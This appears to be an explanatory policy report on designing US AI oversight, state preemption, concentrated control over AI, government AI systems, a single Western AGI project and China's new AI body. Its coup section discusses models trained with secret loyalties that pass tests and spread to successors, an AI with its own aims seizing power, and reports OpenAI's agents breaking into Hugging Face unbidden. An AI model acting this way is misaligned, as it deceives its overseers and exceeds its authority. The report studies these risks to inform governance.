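The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting no more than 45 days, but would have to let the company respond first unless the danger was too urgent. A company that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within another 30. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days.

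Anthropic was not entitled to any of these protections in June. But the bill would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company argued that the law was unconstitutional. The secretary could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. The June controls lasted only 18 days. The secretary, or an officer the secretary chose, would conduct the hearing.

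The bill would make these orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter, however, relied on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could use the same argument to claim that export controls were still available. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have met the bill's test, since weaker models could find the same flaws. An official determined to act would therefore have had a strong reason to use export law again.

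### Standards from outside government

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that any federal AI regulator would now work for the White House. He instead proposes an independent board that writes a safety standard for frontier companies, with auditors who check whether the companies follow it. He thinks companies have already built most of what this system would need, such as published safety plans and outside tests, but nobody independent confirms that they follow their own procedures.

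Accounting provides the model. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write international standards, and for 25 years it was a kind of club. That changed after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

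Accounting standards work partly because governments make companies follow them. If Congress gave an AI standard the same force, officials whom the president can dismiss would probably enforce it. Without that force, a company could ignore the standard. The board that writes the standard might still be useful, because a president can more easily order a regulator to drop a case than rewrite a published standard. Anyone could then see that a company had broken the standard and gone unpunished.

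Accounting also shows that a good standard needs honest auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and it had paid its auditor large consulting fees. The next year Congress created a board to supervise auditors.

The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who decides | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Where a company can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Five members | The president, probably at will | Congress, or perhaps AI companies | Courts |
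| Broad technology agency | The agency's head or heads | The president | Congress, unless it adds fees | Courts |
| Cabinet department | A secretary | The president | Congress, unless it adds fees | Courts |
| Body like FINRA | The body's own staff and board | Depends on its charter; the president can dismiss the official who supervises it | AI companies | The supervising agency, then courts, if it copies FINRA |
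| Licensed assessors | Assessors judge safety plans; the commerce secretary issues orders | The department can revoke a licence; the president can dismiss the secretary | Developers | A hearing, then federal courts in Washington |
| Standards board | Experts write the standard; auditors check it | Not the president, if it copies accounting | A foundation, if it copies accounting | Depends on the law that adopts the standard |

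### Should federal rules replace the states' rules?

Congress must also decide whether states can keep their own AI oversight, whoever runs it at the federal level. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors, and California is setting up a system to approve and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

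The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad plan to displace state AI laws. Trump then tried to displace them without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor and California's Democratic governor both objected.

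Two days after the Slaughter ruling, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The vote was 2–0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No Democratic commissioner remained to write a dissent. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued.

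Supporters of a single federal rule say a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and make it harder for the United States to compete with other countries. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute making this case. There is also a democratic argument for a single rule. A company can't sensibly train one model for Texas and another for California, so the strictest state may set the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there.

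The argument about compliance costs is weaker for the state frontier safety laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace, because those laws mostly apply to a few very rich companies. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, such as a small firm that buys a hiring tool, so many of the companies least able to afford lawyers would still face different laws in different states.

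Federal rules would sometimes be stricter than state rules. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while the bill gives them 72 hours. But a state could not impose a 24-hour deadline, and if the federal rule proved too lenient, every state would be stuck with it until Congress acted.

State officials are also among the few enforcers a president cannot fire, and voters in most states elect their attorney general. California sued OpenAI within four months of the attack on Hugging Face. Evidence from the regulation of investment advisers and banks suggests that state oversight works better alongside a federal regulator than in place of one. California also has reasons to be lenient with AI companies, because they bring it jobs and tax revenue.

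The FRONTIER Act would give states a limited role in enforcing federal law. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers. But a state's case would have to stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A president who wanted to protect a company might have the attorney general file a weak case and settle it on lenient terms.

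In November Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. That would guarantee everyone a minimum of protection and keep the states as a second line of oversight. It would also create disputes about which law is stronger. If a state required reports within 24 hours but exempted models used only inside the company, a court might have to decide whether that was more protective than a federal rule with a longer deadline and no exemption.

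### When AI companies write the rules

Anthropic has publicly called for stricter regulation than most of its rivals have. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the reaction to the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to lawmakers. The draft would have displaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics also doubted that the government would ever use its power to block a dangerous model, because the draft set such a high threshold for doing so. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

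The first two criticisms apply to the FRONTIER Act too, since it displaces state laws in the same three areas and has developers pay their assessors. Its requirement that a catastrophe be imminent is also hard to meet. The leaked bill was therefore not so unusual, and the leak mattered more because it showed that Anthropic had privately asked for less than it supported in public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a tougher plan under his own name. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory outside testing in June. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser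 to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors because many compliance costs are fixed. If a yearly assessment cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from the assessments. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply might escape the strictest rules.

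Amodei's waiting period gives little support to the charge that large companies want to shut out their rivals. It would bind the leading companies first, and they could lose much of their short lead over open-weight models if other developers did not have to wait. The government's secret August framework gives the charge more support, because the largest companies helped shape it.

### What Congress could pass

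Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ending a Senate debate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so an AI law will need some Republican support and probably Trump's signature.

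Trump has shown little interest in a regulator. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In its March policy framework, his administration also preferred existing agencies to a new one, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. If Congress passes nothing, the commerce secretary keeps the powers he used in June.

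The FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to add the floor for state laws, wider incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that hasn't become law by early January lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. That includes any bill for Sanders's department or Thune's office, and Thune will no longer control the Senate's timetable.

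A single regulator might still answer to many congressional committees, as the Department of Homeland Security does. Obernolte and Trahan split their original AI bill into 11 parts because as many as eight House committees could have claimed a say in it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

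States may regulate AI before Congress does. Democrats won six more governorships in November, which gives them 30, and many of their candidates had promised to regulate data centres and digital surveillance. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in May that the longer Congress waits, the harder it gets to override state laws, because states keep passing different ones.

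## Could concentrated control over AI become impossible to undo?

Governments have undone much of the centralisation described so far. Britain abolished the Financial Services Authority, the United States broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, and Congress gave FEMA back work it had lost. The people who ran these bodies gave up their power when the law required it. If any of them had refused, their staff would have stopped taking orders and the police would have removed them.

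Concentrated control over AI may be harder to undo, because AI could do the work of the staff, soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has been a check on those in charge.

### People who can refuse

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and commanders held back from dragging members out. The 190 members who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, noted that citizens' resistance and the soldiers' half-hearted obedience had given parliament time to vote.

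Employees can check a company's leaders in the same way. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman by threatening to leave after the board dismissed him. Refusal doesn't always help accountability, since in this case it overrode the only body that could dismiss him. But the threat worked because OpenAI could not run without its staff.

A plan that needs many people is vulnerable because any of them might refuse. Suppose each person asked to join an illegal plan has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm, and each decides independently. If the plan needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance is 77%.

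Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could reduce the number of helpers a coup needs until a very small group, or one person, could seize power even in an established democracy. This is a forecast about future AI that outperforms people at most work, including military planning and hacking, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. The argument rests on a comparison with ordinary coups, which AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses first.

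One route to such a coup is to openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems. Officials can resign, leak documents or stall, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If the drones, police analysts and ministry clerks are all AI systems that take instructions from one office, nobody in those roles can resist its unlawful orders in these ways.

A model's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might have a model trained to serve him while appearing to serve its users. An army could test the model, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of autonomous weapons. Engineers who used that model to build the next one might pass the loyalty on without knowing it.

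A small group might instead have sole use of an AI that is better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion. The group could start without soldiers, running huge numbers of copies of the AI to gain money, secrets and influence until it was strong enough to take over.

Rulers also need helpers to stay in power. On 9 October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Rulers also have to bargain with people whose labour and taxes they need. A government whose police and workforce were mostly AI would depend much less on both groups. It could also keep copying a loyal AI system for as long as it had computers to run it, whereas loyal officers eventually retire.

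### Where the argument could fail

Armies buy new equipment slowly, and no country is close to replacing all its soldiers with machines. That may not prevent a coup, because plotters need only enough force to take the capital and deter everyone else. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

Developers can also train a model to refuse illegal orders, and one that did so reliably could be a better check than soldiers, who have often obeyed such orders. But a general who wants soldiers to fire on a crowd has to get each of them to do it, while someone who can retrain a model can change every copy at once. The protection therefore depends on who controls changes to the model. Governments may not want the supplier to have that control, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

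People planning a coup would have to trust their AI completely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they could not easily use humans to control the AI while it seized power for them, so an AI with its own aims could take the power for itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to, which should worry a would-be dictator, but a reckless person might still attempt a coup.

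Competition is the main obstacle to irreversible control at present, because a group that misused one company's model would face rivals with similarly strong models. This obstacle weakens if a company keeps its best models for itself, or if AI speeds up research so much that a lead of weeks grows to the equivalent of years.

The claim that such a regime would be permanent is the hardest to test. Dictatorships also end through foreign wars, economic failure and quarrels over who comes next, and AI would not obviously prevent any of these. But a regime that lasted only 40 years could still do terrible damage.

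### Government AI systems already in use

Governments don't need very capable AI to escape checks on their power. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six government uses of AI from conception to the present, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations.

| System | Use | What happened to the checks on it |
|---|---|---|
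| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Police in Xinjiang, China, combine data on residents, above all Uyghurs, and flag people for detention | Little public information exists about oversight |
| Sfera | The Moscow metro takes payment by facial recognition | A 2022 law exempts security agencies from limits on biometric data |
| Lavender | The Israeli military identifies suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a target, checking only that he was male |
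| Facial recognition vans | British police look for suspects in the street | Outside auditors found that officers had wide discretion |
| Flock Safety cameras | American police, businesses and residents track number plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but the reasons are often vague |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam looked for welfare fraud | Officials dismantled it after audits found bias |

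Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if the executive controls it and it combines many sources of data. By that measure, the Xinjiang and Moscow systems are the most centralised. Fewer institutions can veto or restrict such a system, so its operators can easily change its purpose. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying fares easier, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They arrested some former protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had taken place.

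Flock Safety's network is the most fragmented of the six, and no single decision could shut it down. It covers more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses and residents' associations that buy the cameras own the data. Some of them share it informally with the police, and this sharing has let federal agencies get round state laws on number plate data. Flock Safety cannot detect abuse by its users, so when an officer looks up a former girlfriend's car, the company, the police and the camera's owner can each blame the others, which is the problem of many hands again.

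A centralised system is therefore easier to switch off, but there may be nobody in a position to order the shutdown. Amsterdam's system had a single owner, and officials there were willing to act on bad news. The other systems are still spreading, except for Lavender, which the military has reportedly stopped using.

Six cases cannot show which kind of system is worse on average. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English, which leaves out the most secret ones. They also looked for features that enable repression and left it to later research to study features that restrain it. The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says its analysts check each target against international law.

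### One national AI project

Some people want the United States or its allies to merge their leading AI companies into one project, often in the hope that this would be safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines that idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

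A merger would end the race that gives each Western company a reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain may be modest, because teams inside the merged project could still compete and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and expose each other's mistakes, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

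The effect of centralization on a race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose making a powerful new model safe would take six months. A developer nine months ahead can stop and do the work, but one three months ahead would lose first place. Combining all the companies' computers might lengthen the lead, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or even blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A large project could be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China might refuse to pause it. The best Chinese open-weight models are only a short way behind, which leaves little room for error whether or not the projects are combined.

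A single project could improve security because it would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from government experts. But spies would have a stronger motive to attack it, and a big enough project might employ more people in more buildings than the separate companies had. The government could also require separate companies to meet high security standards. Hadshar and Davidson think one project would do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

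They are most worried about concentrated power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in its models. It would also have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to make do with weaker ones. And it would be closer to the government, since a president has time to be deeply involved with one project but not with five. The project could have rules to prevent these problems, such as a duty to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would do so only as long as the rules held. Someone would have to enforce those rules even after the project had become very powerful.

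For these reasons Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that one project would probably do more harm than good. They are very unsure, and say they could be wrong if separate companies are impossible to secure or if regulators fail to slow a race between them. How they weigh the risks also depends on their judgement that AI is less than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims, and someone who puts that risk at 50% might accept more concentrated power to reduce it. They expect the design of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

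One option is to limit a single project to training models and testing their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If the project could not earn money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians, it would have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into political power. The companies would also have their own experts and good models to check its claims.

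A project with a narrow job is easier to police than one with a broad job because outsiders can see when it does something else. For example, if a project may not run advertisements, any advertisement it runs shows that it has broken its rules. But the computers that train a model can also run it, so a project with enough of them to build the most capable AI could run thousands of copies for whatever its leaders wanted without outsiders noticing. A narrow project therefore works only if a strong outside body that it does not control can see what the computers are doing and cut them off.

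The opposite arrangement leaves development with several companies but requires them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This concentrates authority over oversight rather than deployment. The central body could block a model but would have none of its own to misuse.

Rising costs push AI companies to merge, but two companies can share the market and both make a profit if the revenue from a model is more than twice the cost of training it. Costs alone therefore need not produce a single project, though some supporters of one say it will happen anyway and governments should shape it early. Hadshar and Davidson are more worried that one company could use its AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody can catch up. They suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the trained parameters of models built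 with a tenth as much effective computing. Either measure would have to start while the government could still enforce it.

### A world body

Other countries could check a national project, but not a world authority. The case for a world authority is that AI companies and their customers cross borders, as Europe found. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weigh this case in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of trade and environmental treaties.

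A single body can be powerful. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might clash with its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent body, and for years the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that heat the climate. Taking part in a single body also costs less, which matters to poorer countries and campaign groups that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

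Large groups of countries are slow to reach agreement, though. In 1947 it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. On that timetable, negotiations for an AI treaty taking effect in 2026 would have begun in 2015, when chatbots were much less capable.

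Cihon and colleagues also warn that central bodies can be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and the stability that makes it powerful may stop it from adapting. A failed body may discredit later attempts, and one that survives without achieving anything can block better ones. They think a badly designed world body could be worse than none. A world body may also have to choose between having many members and having strict rules, because the countries that lead in AI have the least reason to accept limits. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States later left anyway.

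In 2020 they advised continuing to monitor whether the existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps. Governments have since added more bodies. Canada and France's proposal for an international panel, which the United States had resisted, became the Global Partnership on AI under the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments.

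China then founded its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), though China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

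The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, and KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* quotes him as saying that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members of the new body in August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's land and people. Neither the United States nor any EU member is on the list, so the organisation has no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States.

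A council of members makes the decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. Its tasks are to train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's efforts. None involves inspecting a developer or ordering it to withdraw a model. This limited role fits the trade-off between membership and strictness that Cihon and colleagues described, and it helps explain why the agreement took only a year.

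The organisation could still concentrate power in a less visible way. Most members have little AI industry of their own. If Chinese companies supply the models, the training and the data centres, members may end up with Chinese technical standards that nobody voted for. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and treats the outcome as an open question. A country whose hospitals and schools relied on those systems could leave the organisation much more easily than it could replace the systems.

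China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that the organisation now had 38 founding members, and that work to set it up was continuing, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, the state broadcaster's site Vesti reports. It is too early to judge how the organisation treats a member that disagrees with its host.

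### Keeping authority reversible

Some powers may need to be centralized, so designers have looked for ways to make them easy to take back. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

Cihon and colleagues recommend clauses that end a body's powers on a set date, or regular renegotiation, and say such methods have often worked. In the case of American surveillance law, an expiry date was useful only once the people deciding on renewal knew how the power had been used. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the government wider power to demand business records and set a date for it to lapse. Congress renewed it several times while the public didn't know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and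 then ended the bulk collection.

An expiry date limits power much less if the person who holds that power can renew it. American presidents can declare national emergencies that end after a year unless the president extends them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still extending it more than 45 years later.

An organisation can encrypt a model's trained parameters, or lock a system's controls, and divide the keys so that several people have to cooperate to use or change the model or system. Suppose there are three keyholders, each with a 10% chance of agreeing to something improper and a 1% chance of having lost their key when it is needed.

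| Rule | Chance of improper use | Chance that proper use fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the only key | 10% | 1% |
| Any two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 3% |

The risk in the last column is a real concern. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts on this subject, had to rerun an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key and the software needed all three keys to count the votes. The association then switched to requiring any two.

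The table applies only if the keyholders decide independently. If all three ran federal agencies, the president could dismiss any who refused, now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has removed most protection against dismissal. If three bodies have to agree to switch a system off, any one of them can keep it running. A safer rule requires them to agree to keep it on, so that the system stops when one refuses, as South Korea's soldiers did. That rule would be dangerous for a system that runs a hospital or a power grid, where stopping could kill people.

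A court can test a decision more easily when officials have to publish their reasons for it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that its stated reason was contrived, and the government dropped the question. The same department gave Anthropic hardly any reasons when it led the company to shut down two models in June 2026, so a judge would have had much less to check against the facts.

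Appeals can correct individual decisions without stopping the system that produces them. From 2015 an Australian government scheme, later known as Robodebt, used a crude automated calculation to claim that welfare recipients owed money, and it wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people. Some of them appealed to a tribunal, which ruled in 2017 that the method was unlawful. The government cancelled those people's debts and did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, but it kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years, until it conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019. An appeal body for AI decisions would need the power to suspend a system as well as correct individual decisions.

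The little direct evidence about AI comes from Sania and colleagues. Logging the purpose of a search did not stop American police from writing vague reasons, and human review did little in the reported Lavender cases because analysts were under pressure to work fast. Audits led Amsterdam to drop SlimmeCheck, but British police are expanding their use of facial recognition vans, which outside auditors also examined. Audits alone don't explain the difference. Amsterdam's officials were willing to act on the findings, and they were still only testing the system.

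Amsterdam also still had caseworkers who could assess welfare applications without the software, so ending it cost the city little more than the money already spent. A department that had dismissed its caseworkers five years earlier would have had to keep the biased system running while it hired and trained new ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which helps if one supplier fails or has built a hidden loyalty into its AI. Keeping enough staff who can do the work themselves also means that some people can refuse to do it, but a finance ministry may see only the cost of paying people for work a machine already does.
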